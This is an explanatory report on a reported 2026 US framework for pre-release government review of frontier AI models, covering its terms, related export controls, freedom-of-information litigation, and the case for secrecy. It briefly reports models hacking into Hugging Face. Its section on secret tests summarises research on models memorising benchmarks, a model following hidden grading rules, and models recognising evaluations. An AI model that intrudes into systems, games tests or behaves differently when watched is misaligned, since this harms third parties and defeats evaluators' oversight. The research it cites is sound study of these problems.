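Nearly all the reported terms come from two Axios stories, *Inside Trump's AI framework* and the story on incident reporting. The first draws on several people briefed on the White House meetings. No public document confirms these terms. The table compares them with the text of the order.

| Subject | Documented in the order | Reported by unnamed sources |
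|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those above a classified cyber threshold | Closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, with neither phrase clearly defined |
| Open models | Not mentioned | Excluded, with a statement that the framework does not restrict them after release |
| When to share a model | Developers may ask about models still under development | Officials encouraged companies to share versions as close to release as possible |
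| Security during the review | Requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk, with no details | High-security storage, detailed logs of who uses the model, and limits on employees' access |
| Who carries out the review | Not specified beyond "the Federal Government" | Officials from several parts of the administration, with no single office in charge |
| Trusted partners | Chosen jointly by developer and government | Unclear who qualifies, or whether foreign governments can |
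| Public reporting of incidents | Not mentioned | No process for it |

These reports agree with one another and mostly fit the order. But if the attendees had no copies of the framework, their accounts are better evidence of the subjects it covers than of its exact wording.

The largest gap is the definition of a covered model. One of Axios' sources said the government was in effect telling companies that they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The gap would matter less if the NSA answered each developer quickly, but Axios also reported that how to engage the government was still an open question. The reported definition may also be broader than the order's. Its phrase "national security risks" could include help with biological weapons, or it could be a source's loose description of the cyber threshold.

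The exclusion of open models goes beyond the order, which does not distinguish between open and closed models. The government can still test an open model after release without the company's consent, but by then the developer can't withdraw it. Excluding open models from pre-release review therefore removes the only chance for a bad result to change what the public receives.

Asking for nearly finished versions gives the government a model close to the one people will use, which makes the results more relevant. But with at most 30 days before trusted partners get the model, a developer would have little time to fix a serious flaw unless it postponed the release.

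The reported security terms address a risk the Congressional Research Service had raised in July, when it warned that keeping sensitive details of many companies' models in federal systems could make those systems a target. Axios doesn't say whether the limits on employees' access apply to government staff or the developer's. The order mentions insider risk in a clause on what the government receives, which suggests the limits apply to government staff.

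Incident reporting became more pressing while officials were finishing the framework. According to Forlini, OpenAI confirmed in July that its models had hacked into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Anthropic later reported three similar incidents involving its own models. The framework reportedly has no process for companies to tell the public about harm caused by a model that is not yet on sale. The European Union's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, but to regulators rather than the public.

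### How voluntary the arrangement is

The law firm Ropes & Gray, in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), calls the order "voluntary in form" but says it creates considerable machinery for reviewing models before release. Whether companies feel free to stay out of the framework depends partly on what else the government can do to them, and the government showed some of that power within days of the signing.

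On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under export-control law, which governments normally use to keep sensitive goods and technology from going abroad. According to Protect Democracy's letter, which has the most detailed chronology, Anthropic had ninety minutes to comply. The letter takes this figure from a complaint in a lawsuit against the government. The department later let "trusted partner" organisations on an undisclosed list use Mythos 5 again, and it lifted the controls entirely on 30 June.

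Accounts of the order's scope differ. Protect Democracy describes a worldwide suspension, while a September Bloomberg report, republished by Business Standard as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, describes a ban on releasing the models to foreign nationals. Both could be true if Anthropic had no quick way to check its users' nationality. The Congressional Research Service also recorded that the administration had required Anthropic to suspend access, so it is well established that the suspension was compulsory.

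The sequence closely resembles the framework's. The government restricted the models, worked with Anthropic to strengthen their security, allowed chosen partners to use one of them, and then permitted general access. The main difference is that Anthropic had no choice. Executive Order 14409 did not prevent this, because its ban on licensing applies only to powers created by Section 3.

OpenAI's case is less well documented. According to Protect Democracy's letter, the company agreed through informal negotiation, with no public order, to limit its forthcoming models to partners vetted by the government. The letter cites a CNBC story of 26 June whose headline attributes the limit to a government request. Forlini reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 9 July after working closely with the government. If GPT-5.6 was the model in question, the limit lasted about two weeks. Neither side appears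 to have published the terms or the list of partners.

OpenAI agreed to this limit while the controls on Anthropic were still in force. Those controls may have influenced its decision, but no public evidence shows that officials threatened OpenAI. The company may also have agreed willingly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in June that the executive order "gets the balance right". Google, which faced no reported restriction, also gave the government early access to a model in July.

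Shortly before the Mythos preview came out, the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The label bars defence contractors from using the company's technology, and Anthropic sued. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that giving officials a say over trusted partners could let them punish companies in conflict with the administration, according to Tom's Hardware. His concern has some basis because the NSA, whose director decides which models are covered, is part of the Defense Department. But the NSA kept working with Anthropic throughout the dispute, according to Business Standard.

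GOLD EAGLE is weaker evidence of pressure. The White House, the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security launched this AI cybersecurity clearinghouse on 14 July, as required by Section 2 of the order. It is meant to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm which are real and decide which to patch first. It deals with flaws in other software, not the dangers of the AI models themselves, so it is not a testing agreement.

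Companies join the GOLD EAGLE clearinghouse voluntarily, and according to Protect Democracy no new statute supports it. In August the group asked for the terms of participation and the names of the companies, which the government had not released. An existing law on sharing cyber threat information gave companies a reason to take part by protecting them from some liability, but that protection was due to expire on 30 September unless Congress renewed it. Like the framework, the clearinghouse therefore shows that the government prefers not to disclose terms, but it doesn't show that anyone had to join.

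The framework itself is voluntary. The order contains no penalty for staying out, and nobody has reported one in the unpublished text. But "voluntary" describes a developer's overall position poorly, because a company that declines the review still faces export controls that the government has shown it will use at very short notice. The most informative case would be a developer that refused a review and released a powerful model anyway, but no such case is public.

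### The request to let the United States test first

Politico reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from Britain's AISI until the United States had reviewed them. Politico cited a person familiar with the matter and a senior administration official, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and the senior official described it as "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

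The stated purpose of the request was to secure American systems before partners received the models. Under the order, the government may similarly see a model before "other trusted partners" do. If an allied evaluator counts as a trusted partner, the framework itself might give Britain access only after the US government. Axios' sources could not tell in August whether foreign governments qualified, so the request may have been part of the framework or separate from it.

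The companies' conduct does not settle how firmly the policy applied. Anthropic did not give AISI its Mythos 5.1 model, explaining that the model was available only to certain American organisations. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. In a letter to a parliamentary committee earlier in September, AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that AISI had not received Mythos 5.1, but wrote that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. American officials may have reviewed Astra first. Mint's inference that Anthropic was following the White House's request is plausible, but no public document links the request to Anthropic's decision, and Bloomberg reported that the company had given AISI no explanation.

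The administration soon changed its mind. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan, the British AI minister, confirmed the next day that AISI would keep its early access. His statement is the firmest evidence in the episode because he made it publicly and under his own name. Asked how long the arrangement would last, he said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

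Neither government appears to have published the request or the terms of its withdrawal, even though the policy decided whether an ally could test the most capable American models. As far as anyone has reported, the policy was only ever a request, and the companies were legally free to ignore it.

### Where the framework stood in December 2026

Later changes in the US government have made the framework's role less clear. On 4 October Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force", a group of senior officials led by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, to coordinate federal work on AI. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed Clayton's appointment but said it was still unknown whether the role would include reviewing the most advanced models, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*.

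The group announced on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, as The Straits Times noted. This probably isn't a legal duty yet, because the group's charter reportedly lists whether to require such reports by law as a question to study (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*).

The group adopted the charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day work period that ends in mid-February 2027. It also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's council of science advisers, covering cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The last two subjects fall outside the cyber tests in Executive Order 14409, so the work could lead to a wider review than the order set up.

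On 3 December, officials met the companies that had signed the separate White House accord in September. The companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to aim for a first board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). CNA's account of the White House's statement does not mention the August framework.

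The White House declined in August to say which companies had agreed to take part in the framework, and no list appears to have come out since. It is also not publicly known whether the NSA director has designated any model as covered, or whether the framework replaces CAISI's agreements with the same developers or operates alongside them. The order gives the government no power to stop a developer from releasing a model after a review finds a serious danger, and nobody who has seen the framework's text has described a procedure for that situation.

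## Can freedom of information law force an agreement into the open?

Freedom of information law can force a government to release a testing agreement even when the company objects, but it has not yet done so for the August 2026 framework. On 30 October the US government refused to release any of the framework's seven pages, and no court appears to have ruled on the refusal. National security is the strongest of the government's three grounds for refusing, although an official had earlier implied that the document was unclassified. Requesters in Britain and the European Union can also argue that release is in the public interest, which officials there must often weigh before refusing.

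### How a FOIA request works

Under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), anyone may ask a US federal agency for records it holds, without giving a reason, and the agency normally has 20 working days to decide. The act applies to the copies of companies' agreements in an agency's files, but not to the companies themselves. It covers only existing records, so an agency doesn't have to write up testing that it arranged by phone.

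The Freedom of Information Act does not cover the president's immediate staff, so requesters have to choose their agency carefully. The Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), which coordinates national cyber policy, accepts requests but does not process them for the separate White House Office, according to its *FOIA and Legal* page. Requesters could not use the Act to obtain a document held only by the White House Office.

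If an agency refuses a request, the requester can appeal within the agency and then sue. If the agency misses its deadline, the requester can usually sue straight away. The agency has to justify its refusal in court, usually with a "Vaughn index", named after a 1973 case, which lists each withheld record and the reason for withholding it. The judge may read the records privately and order their release. When the existence of a record is itself secret, an agency may refuse to confirm or deny that it has one. It could give that answer about an agreement whose existence or parties the government has not disclosed.

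Freedom of information requests are often slow. In one quarter of 2025, the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) received 124 requests, processed 33 and had a backlog of 280 (ONCD, 2025). At that rate, the backlog alone would take more than two years to clear. A lawsuit doesn't guarantee a quick or useful answer either. In November 2022, a Cato Institute researcher requested a Justice Department analysis, called for by an executive order, of a possible government digital currency. The department refused, citing legal advice and internal deliberation, and the researcher's lawsuit was dismissed four years after the request, according to the Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump's DOJ Protecting Biden's CBDC Plan?* (2026).

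### The four exemptions that matter

FOIA has nine exemptions, of which four are the most relevant to AI testing.

Exemption 1 protects national security secrets. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (2025), the information must meet the criteria of Executive Order 13526, the 2009 order on classification, and officials must have properly classified it under that order. To meet the criteria, the information must concern a listed subject, such as intelligence methods or the vulnerabilities of systems related to national security, and an official must be able to describe the damage that disclosure could cause. The order forbids officials to classify information to hide lawbreaking, avoid embarrassment or restrain competition.

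Judges usually defer to the government on national security, but their deference has limits. In a September 2025 case over intelligence records, a federal judge held that boilerplate explanations did not justify withholding under Exemption 1 or Exemption 3, according to a Department of Justice summary (2025).

Exemption 3 applies when another statute bars disclosure. That statute must leave the agency no discretion, set particular criteria for withholding, or name particular types of information. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite Exemption 3. The agency must show that the record contains the kind of information the statute protects. The Department of Justice keeps a table of the statutes that courts have accepted, including one that protects the names of employees who bring complaints to an inspector general.

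Exemption 4 protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from someone outside the government. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media (2019), when it rejected lower courts' requirement of proof that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. It did not decide whether that assurance is always necessary. An AI developer that marks the design of its filters as secret and gets a promise of confidentiality from the evaluator would probably meet the test.

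Exemption 5 covers memos and letters within or between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. Drafts and advice that officials wrote before a decision qualify under the deliberative process privilege, but the decision itself generally doesn't. Confidential legal advice also qualifies. The presidential communications privilege protects exchanges with the president and close advisers, and can extend to final documents.

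Exemption 5 usually does not cover papers exchanged with outsiders. In Department of the Interior v. Klamath Water Users Protective Association (2001), the Supreme Court held that papers from Native American tribes advising the department on water rights were not internal, because the tribes were arguing for their own interests. AI companies negotiating the terms of their own testing are in a similar position.

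Even when an exemption fits, FOIA has required agencies since 2016 to show that they reasonably foresee harm to an interest the exemption protects, unless another law prohibits disclosure. In a 2021 case brought by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, the D.C. Circuit held that an agency must explain this harm concretely for the records at issue. According to the *2025 Chief Freedom of Information Act Officer Report* (2026) of the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD), ONCD states in its reply letters that it considered foreseeable harm, but a standard sentence saying so would not satisfy the court by itself. The requirement adds less to Exemption 1, because classification already depends on expected damage, and it does not override Exemption 3.

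The other duty is to release any passage that officials can reasonably separate from the exempt ones. If a testing agreement contained one secret threshold, the agency would have to black out the threshold and release the rest, unless another exemption covered it.

### What a cooperative research agreement adds

The statute on cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs), 15 U.S.C. 3710a, has two confidentiality rules, and the one protecting a partner's trade secrets and commercial information is mandatory. That rule uses Exemption 4's definition of "confidential", so the Argus Leader test also applies to it.

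The laboratory's director decides whether to use the five-year protection to withhold a project's results from FOIA requesters. The protection can apply to results that Exemption 4 does not cover, since that exemption is limited to information the government obtains from others. In 2010, for example, a federal appeals court in New York ordered the Federal Reserve to release records of its emergency loans to banks, reasoning that the Federal Reserve had made the loans itself and had not obtained that information from the banks. A score that CAISI produces by testing a company's model might likewise fall outside Exemption 4, but under a CRADA the director could still withhold it.

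Neither rule makes a whole agreement secret. The parties' names, the length of the access period and the evaluator's right to publish do not become trade secrets just because they appear in a CRADA. The rules may not apply to CAISI's main agreements, since NIST described its first ones with OpenAI and Anthropic as memoranda of understanding. Without the texts, outsiders can't tell whether any of them is also a CRADA.

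### Protect Democracy's request and lawsuit

Protect Democracy sent its requests of 7 August to four agencies: ONCD, the White House's science policy office, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department bureau that runs export controls. Its *Freedom of Information Act Request for Records Relating to Federal Oversight* (2026) covered the framework's text, its legal basis, and the companies that had joined it or been invited to join. It also covered the terms, legal basis and participants of GOLD EAGLE, the government's clearinghouse for software flaws. The group asked for expedited processing and for any passages that the agencies could separate from exempt material.

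ONCD replied on 17 August that it would need more than 20 days, and Protect Democracy appealed the next day, according to the *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026). By the end of August, no agency had produced a record or agreed to speed up its search. Protect Democracy sued all four agencies on 1 September in the federal district court in Washington. According to its *Complaint* (2026), the group was not asking for the classified tests or the threshold that determines which models are covered.

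The group also asked for a preliminary injunction, an early court order, requiring the agencies to finish searching by 15 September and to release the records, or justify withholding them, by 30 September. Protect Democracy argues in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) that later disclosure would be of little use, because new models were already going through the review and Congress was about to decide whether to renew a law that GOLD EAGLE depended on. Allen's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists the supporting declarations, including one from Josh Becker, a state senator in California, where legislators were then considering AI standards without having seen the federal framework.

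On 15 September the two sides filed a joint report that narrowed the request to four categories. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them as the framework's text, records that disclosed the terms of GOLD EAGLE to AI companies, documents identifying the framework's trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for both programmes. The request no longer has a separate category for the participating companies, so even a complete victory might not produce a full list of them.

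ONCD replied for all four agencies on 30 October. It had found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld all of them in full. Protect Democracy posted the letter and the Vaughn index. The table groups the index's entries by type.

| Record | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", a Word document | 7 | 31 July | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security, with discussion of legal authorities | 7 | 24 May | 5 |
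| 28 emails and letters telling AI companies which trusted partners could use a covered model before release | 46 | 25 June to 17 September | 1, 3 and 4 |

The Information reported that the refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September. Agreeing to search for records and answer by a certain date does not normally waive the right to claim exemptions, so the refusal did not necessarily breach the agreement.

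The government released only the index, but the index gives the framework's title and length, and the date supports the White House's claim that it finished the document by 1 August. The reference to "a covered model" suggests that officials had treated at least one model as covered, though the index names none. Some of those 28 records predate the framework, so the government was approving trusted partners before it finished writing the common terms.

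The index also has no record described as the terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. The government pointed only to the draft executive order for the legal authority behind both programmes, and that draft was written nine days before President Trump signed the final order. The four agencies may hold no later legal analysis, or they may have searched too narrowly. Protect Democracy could challenge the search as well as the exemptions. The NSA and CISA, two of the three bodies that Executive Order 14409 put in charge of the framework, are not defendants and may hold other records.

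### Does Exemption 1 cover the framework?

The executive order classified the tests but not the framework. On 3 August a White House official defended keeping the framework private, telling Axios that "just because things are unclassified" did not mean officials would "broadcast them to everyone". Companies saw the text the next day. Yet by 30 October the government was claiming Exemption 1, which applies only to properly classified information.

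Several explanations could reconcile the claim with the remark. The official may have been mistaken or speaking generally, the framework may have contained a classified passage that the official did not consider, or officials may have classified some or all of it after 3 August. Bot Mutiny does not report who ordered the classification or when it took place.

Executive Order 13526 allows an agency to classify a document after receiving a FOIA request for it, provided the government has not already officially released the information to the public. The private showing on 4 August probably would not count as such a release. The agency must classify each document individually, under the direction of its head, deputy head or a designated senior official. If officials classified the framework after 7 August, the government would need to show that a senior official made a decision about that particular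 document. The anonymous remark would be useful evidence for Protect Democracy, but it would not bind the government.

The document may not have been classified when it was shown at the meeting, which included several smaller companies. It is unlikely that everyone there had the necessary clearance. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that details would go only to companies taking part in the process. A government can ban copying of a document whether or not it is classified, so a ban would not show that this one was. If officials sent the trusted-partner records by ordinary email, the contents were probably unclassified at the time.

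The government will also have to explain the harm more precisely. According to Bot Mutiny, the letter predicts "grave damage" to national security. The classification order uses "serious damage" for information marked Secret and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret, so the phrase matches neither. This may be loose drafting that an official could correct in a sworn statement.

The answer depends largely on how much of the seven pages is classified. The executive order requires officials to mark which portions of a classified document are classified and which are not. A passage on how the NSA measures hacking ability could plausibly qualify for classification. It is harder to see how disclosing the reported clause on open models would damage national security. Its substance is already public, in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) among other places, and the clause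 does not help anyone attack a computer system.

### The claims under Exemptions 3, 4 and 5

The government relied on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to claim Exemption 3. The Act meets the exemption's formal test because it cites Exemption 3 and requires agencies to withhold "cyber threat indicators" (details such as a software weakness or the signs of an attack) and "defensive measures" shared with the government. But officials wrote the framework, and it reportedly deals with procedures for reviewing models. The Act doesn't seem to cover the framework unless the framework reproduces technical information that a company supplied.

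The Act's expiry date is a smaller obstacle to the government's claim than the type of information involved. According to the complaint, the law had already lapsed for about six weeks in autumn 2025 and was due to lapse again on 30 September 2026. By then the Senate had passed a bill that would extend it to 11 December, while the House's competing bill had no extension. The outcome would decide whether the Act was fully in force when ONCD sent its letter. But a saving clause preserves the Act's protections for information obtained under it before it expires. Every record in the index dates from before 30 September, so a lapse would not by itself defeat the claim.

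The NSA's own statute might have given the government a stronger argument. It exempts information about the agency's functions and activities from disclosure, and courts have applied it broadly. It could protect passages on how the NSA decides which models are covered. Bot Mutiny's account of the letter mentions only the 2015 Act.

Exemption 5 is more contestable. The government invoked the presidential communications, deliberative process and attorney-client privileges across the records for which it claimed this exemption. The deliberative process privilege suits the draft executive order, but it fits the framework poorly if the framework is final, as the White House implied by saying it was complete. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026) reports that defenders of the secrecy have also argued that the framework is still evolving. However, a policy can be final for now even if officials expect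 to revise it.

Another difficulty is that the companies received a draft and sent back marked-up changes, according to *Scoop* (2026), Axios' September story on incident reporting. Klamath suggests that such an exchange is not internal to the government, because the companies had their own interests in the terms. The government could answer that the final text is still its own document, regardless of who commented on the drafts.

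The remaining ground for withholding the framework is the presidential communications privilege, which lets an agency withhold a record that reflects communications with the president or close advisers. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, filed a separate FOIA request for the framework and told The Daily Signal that ONCD and the implementing agencies "do not have executive privilege". That is too sweeping, since agencies can invoke this privilege, but a 2013 case supports his broader point. A federal judge ordered the Obama administration to release an unclassified presidential directive on global development because the White House had distributed it well beyond the president's close advisers as a policy for agencies to carry out. The framework has reached people even further from the president, including company employees, though the 2013 case involved no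 claim of classification.

The government did not claim Exemption 4 for the framework, which makes sense because officials wrote it and it applies to many companies. It did claim the exemption for the trusted partners' names, which it said came from confidential customer lists. That claim is reasonable under Argus Leader if the developers keep those lists private, but it would be weaker for any partner that has publicly announced its early access.

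Bot Mutiny found no ruling on these claims in the documents it had reviewed by 6 November, and none appears to have come out since. A judge could read all seven pages privately in less than an hour. Courts usually defer to the government on national security, so release of a redacted framework is more likely than full release, and the judge may uphold the complete refusal.

### Britain

AISI is subject to Britain's Freedom of Information Act 2000 because it is part of a government department. Parliament excluded another new research body, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, from the Act in 2022, but AISI has no such exclusion. The department normally has 20 working days to answer a request. A dissatisfied requester can ask for an internal review and then complain to the Information Commissioner, an independent regulator who can order disclosure. After that, the requester can appeal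 to a tribunal.

The main difference from American law is the public interest test. Many British exemptions are "qualified", meaning the department must release the information unless the public interest in withholding it outweighs the public interest in disclosing it. The exemptions for commercial interests and national security are both qualified. To use the commercial one, the department must also show that disclosure would harm, or would be likely to harm, someone's commercial interests. Under the American FOIA, a judge who finds that Exemption 1 or 4 properly applies does not then weigh the public interest in disclosure.

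Some British exemptions are absolute, meaning they apply whatever the public interest in disclosure. One covers information supplied by, or relating to, the intelligence agencies, including GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. If GCHQ helped with AISI's cyber tests, this exemption could cover parts of the test records, and the department might refuse even to confirm that it held them.

Another absolute exemption covers information received in confidence, but it probably doesn't protect a whole agreement, because it applies only to information that an authority obtained from someone else. In 2006 a tribunal held that the agreed terms of a contract between Derry City Council, which owned an airport, and the airline Ryanair were not information the council had "obtained" from Ryanair, and it ordered disclosure. By the same reasoning, the exemption wouldn't cover a clause giving AISI six weeks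 with a model, because both parties would have agreed to it, but an attached description of the company's safeguards could still be confidential.

No decision by the Commissioner on AISI's access agreements appears to be public, so this reasoning remains untested for AI. A requester could argue that the department has already published memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so it would be hard to claim that disclosing an agreement with a developer is harmful in itself. The department could reply that those texts contain almost nothing about testing. It could also withhold passages whose release would harm relations with the United States, particularly if American officials had supplied them in confidence.

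The minister refused to give Parliament a "running commentary" on which models AISI tests, but the department could not answer a freedom of information request that way. It would have to cite a specific exemption and, if that exemption was qualified, explain how it had weighed the public interest.

### The European Union and the vaccine contracts

Regulation 1049/2001 gives EU citizens and residents a right of access to documents held by the European Commission and other EU institutions. The Commission may withhold a document to protect a company's commercial interests, but only if the harm from disclosure is reasonably foreseeable and not purely hypothetical. Even then, it must release the document if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. This override does not apply where disclosure would harm public security, defence or international relations. As in the United States,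 the institution must release the parts of a document that no exception covers.

The closest precedent for testing agreements concerns Covid-19 vaccines. In 2020 and 2021 the European Commission bought vaccines from several drug companies under contracts that it later released with heavy redactions. Some members of the European Parliament and a group of private individuals sued separately for fuller versions. On 17 July 2024 the EU's General Court partly annulled the Commission's refusals in both cases, Auken and Others v Commission and Courtois and Others v Commission.

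One dispute was over the indemnification clauses, under which governments would reimburse companies for compensation they had to pay if a vaccine caused harm. The Commission argued that disclosure would damage the companies' commercial interests, but the court held that it had not shown how fuller access to these clauses would do so. The court left other redactions in place, so the applicants did not win the complete contracts.

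The court also examined the declarations in which the EU's negotiators stated that they had no conflicts of interest. The Commission had released these but withheld the negotiators' names to protect their privacy. The court accepted that the public could not check for conflicts without knowing who had signed, and found that the applicants had shown a specific public interest in the names.

The judgments suggest that the Commission would have to justify each redaction in a contract with an AI developer with a reason that fits the clause. "Commercial confidentiality" might justify removing a description of the company's safeguards, but it would be a poor reason to remove the clause on who pays if a test causes damage. The cases are less helpful on cyber or weapons tests, because a public interest in disclosure cannot override the public security exception and judges give the institution more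 latitude.

The Commission appealed both judgments to the Court of Justice, whose ruling is final. Under FOIA, an American judge can order an agency to hand over a record, but the General Court can only annul a refusal, and the institution must then decide again. The vaccine judgments came about three years after the requests, and by then the emergency that led to the contracts was over.

In May 2025 the same court annulled the Commission's response to a New York Times request for text messages between the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, and the chief executive of Pfizer. The Commission had said it did not hold the messages, and the court found that it had not credibly explained why. If an EU body arranged an AI test by text message and later claimed to have no record of it, it would have to explain what it had searched and what had happened to the messages.

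## What are the reasons for keeping an agreement secret?

There are six main arguments for secrecy, and some are strong. Evaluators have good reason to hide test questions, working attacks and companies' trade secrets. But these mostly appear in test files and technical documents, not in agreements. None of the six is a general reason to hide that an agreement exists, who signed it, or what its standard clauses are.

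The White House itself has said little about why the framework should be secret. An official said in August that the government need not "broadcast" unclassified documents to everyone, but this gives no reason for withholding this one. Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* reports that the White House did not respond when asked for its reasons. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued* reports a slightly fuller position, that parts of the evaluation need to stay secret and that national security tests could contain classified information. That is a reason to withhold the tests, but the framework is a separate document.

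In commitments made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, AI companies promised public transparency about their own safety work, except where it would increase risk or reveal sensitive commercial information "to a degree disproportionate to the societal benefit". *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) quotes the passage, which also asks companies to share with governments what they can't publish. The commitments don't cover agreements with governments, but their exceptions for risk and commercial harm underlie the first three arguments below.

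### Published tests can be trained for or evaded

Once the questions from a test of a model's abilities are online, they can end up in companies' training data, and the model may then repeat memorised answers. A developer could also train on the questions deliberately. In either case, the score is a poor guide to how the model would handle a new problem, so the evaluator should keep its questions private.

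Evidence that models memorise tests became much stronger in 2026. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which have not had the later training that turns models into assistants. The researchers gave each model questions from public tests and let it keep writing after it had answered. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base then wrote out other questions from the same tests, with their answers. It reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and copied a spelling mistake. A comparable DeepSeek model reproduced 9%. When the researchers gave no credit for reproduced questions, ERNIE's average across 20 tests fell from 85 to 69, and it dropped from first of the four models to last.

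The same paper covers models that carry out tasks as agents. It cites an earlier study in which the Chinese model Kimi K3.1, in 23% of its attempts, stated rules that appeared only in the hidden grading tests. Its predecessor never did. Kimi K3.1 kept following such a rule even after the researchers changed the task to contradict it. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach and gave no vocal ranges. When the researchers asked the model to list its instructions, it gave all four ranges that the hidden tests checked.

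Some tests measure abilities that developers like to advertise, but a state evaluator mostly measures dangers, which gives developers a different incentive. A developer that knew the questions could train its model to refuse them without training it to refuse similar requests. If it knew the threshold for a "covered frontier model", it could also aim just below it.

*Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) found that, for widely used public models, leaked tests raise scores but rarely change which model comes first. This is more reassuring for a customer choosing between products than for a government, which compares each score with a fixed threshold. Inflation therefore matters to the government even if every model benefits equally.

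Models may also recognise that they are in a test and behave differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), which has two co-authors from AISI, showed 12 models transcripts from tests and from real use and asked which were which. Given one of each, the models picked out the test between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In all three closed model families, the newest model did best. The study measured only whether models could recognise a test when asked, so it doesn't show how they act on it. But *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment of a leading model because the model so often mentioned that it was in a test.

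Keeping test questions secret helps only a little to stop a model from recognising a test, because the model can also recognise it by its style. Secrecy does not rule out memorisation either. In *Benchmark Contamination*, Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) distinguish five ways an answer can reach a model, and argue that a private set of questions only prevents the model from training on the questions themselves. The model may still have trained on the published material behind the questions, on later news of how an event turned out, or on so many similar problems that it knows the pattern. It may also find the answer during the test, for example in files that the testers left in its environment. They think questions in some fields, including cybersecurity, usually depend on public sources.

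Blocking one route is still worthwhile, particularly because it is the easiest for a developer to exploit on purpose, but outsiders also need to know what the evaluator did about the other four. Angulo and colleagues propose that evaluators report, with each score, how they controlled for contamination and how hard they tried to draw out the model's abilities. Only 13% of the documents in their audit reported how hard the evaluators tried. Evaluators could publish both without releasing any questions.

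This argument therefore supports keeping secret part of the methods (questions, answers, exact thresholds and details of the test environment) and part of the results, such as full transcripts. Some questions may not need to stay secret permanently. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that most of the useful information in a partly leaked test comes from the few questions that are still hard and unexposed, so an evaluator loses less by publishing old and easy ones. The argument for secrecy applies to the agreement's text only if the text includes a test or a threshold. Stan similarly argues that the government could publish the August 2026 framework's parameters without the contents of the tests.

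### Details could help attackers and rival states

Testing AI models for dangerous abilities produces dangerous information. A hacking test may contain a working attack, and its results may show which safeguards failed. When the UK government founded AISI, it said in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that only governments can run evaluations on national security because these require "very sensitive knowledge".

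Even Hickok (2026), a critic of the US order, accepts part of this argument, writing in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that classifying the cyber tests stops adversaries from working out which attacks the government can and can't detect. A columnist in Semafor's *View* adds that early access gives the government a head start on offensive and defensive cyber capabilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. If the government wants to use what it learns against rivals, it still has a reason for secrecy after a company fixes a flaw.

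The argument for secrecy is weakest where it assumes that keeping information from attackers makes everyone else safer, because defenders need information too, and more of them are outside government than inside. Homeland Security News Wire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* calls transparency a founding principle of information security, citing open-source software and programmes that pay outsiders to find flaws. It also argues that adversaries will eventually get advanced AI, so time to repair systems is limited.

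The best argument for secrecy is that security researchers usually keep a flaw private until someone has fixed it. OpenAI, for example, repaired two flaws in ChatGPT Agent before describing them publicly. But this practice only justifies delaying disclosure. Permanent secrecy makes more sense for instructions on making a biological weapon, because no software update can make them harmless.

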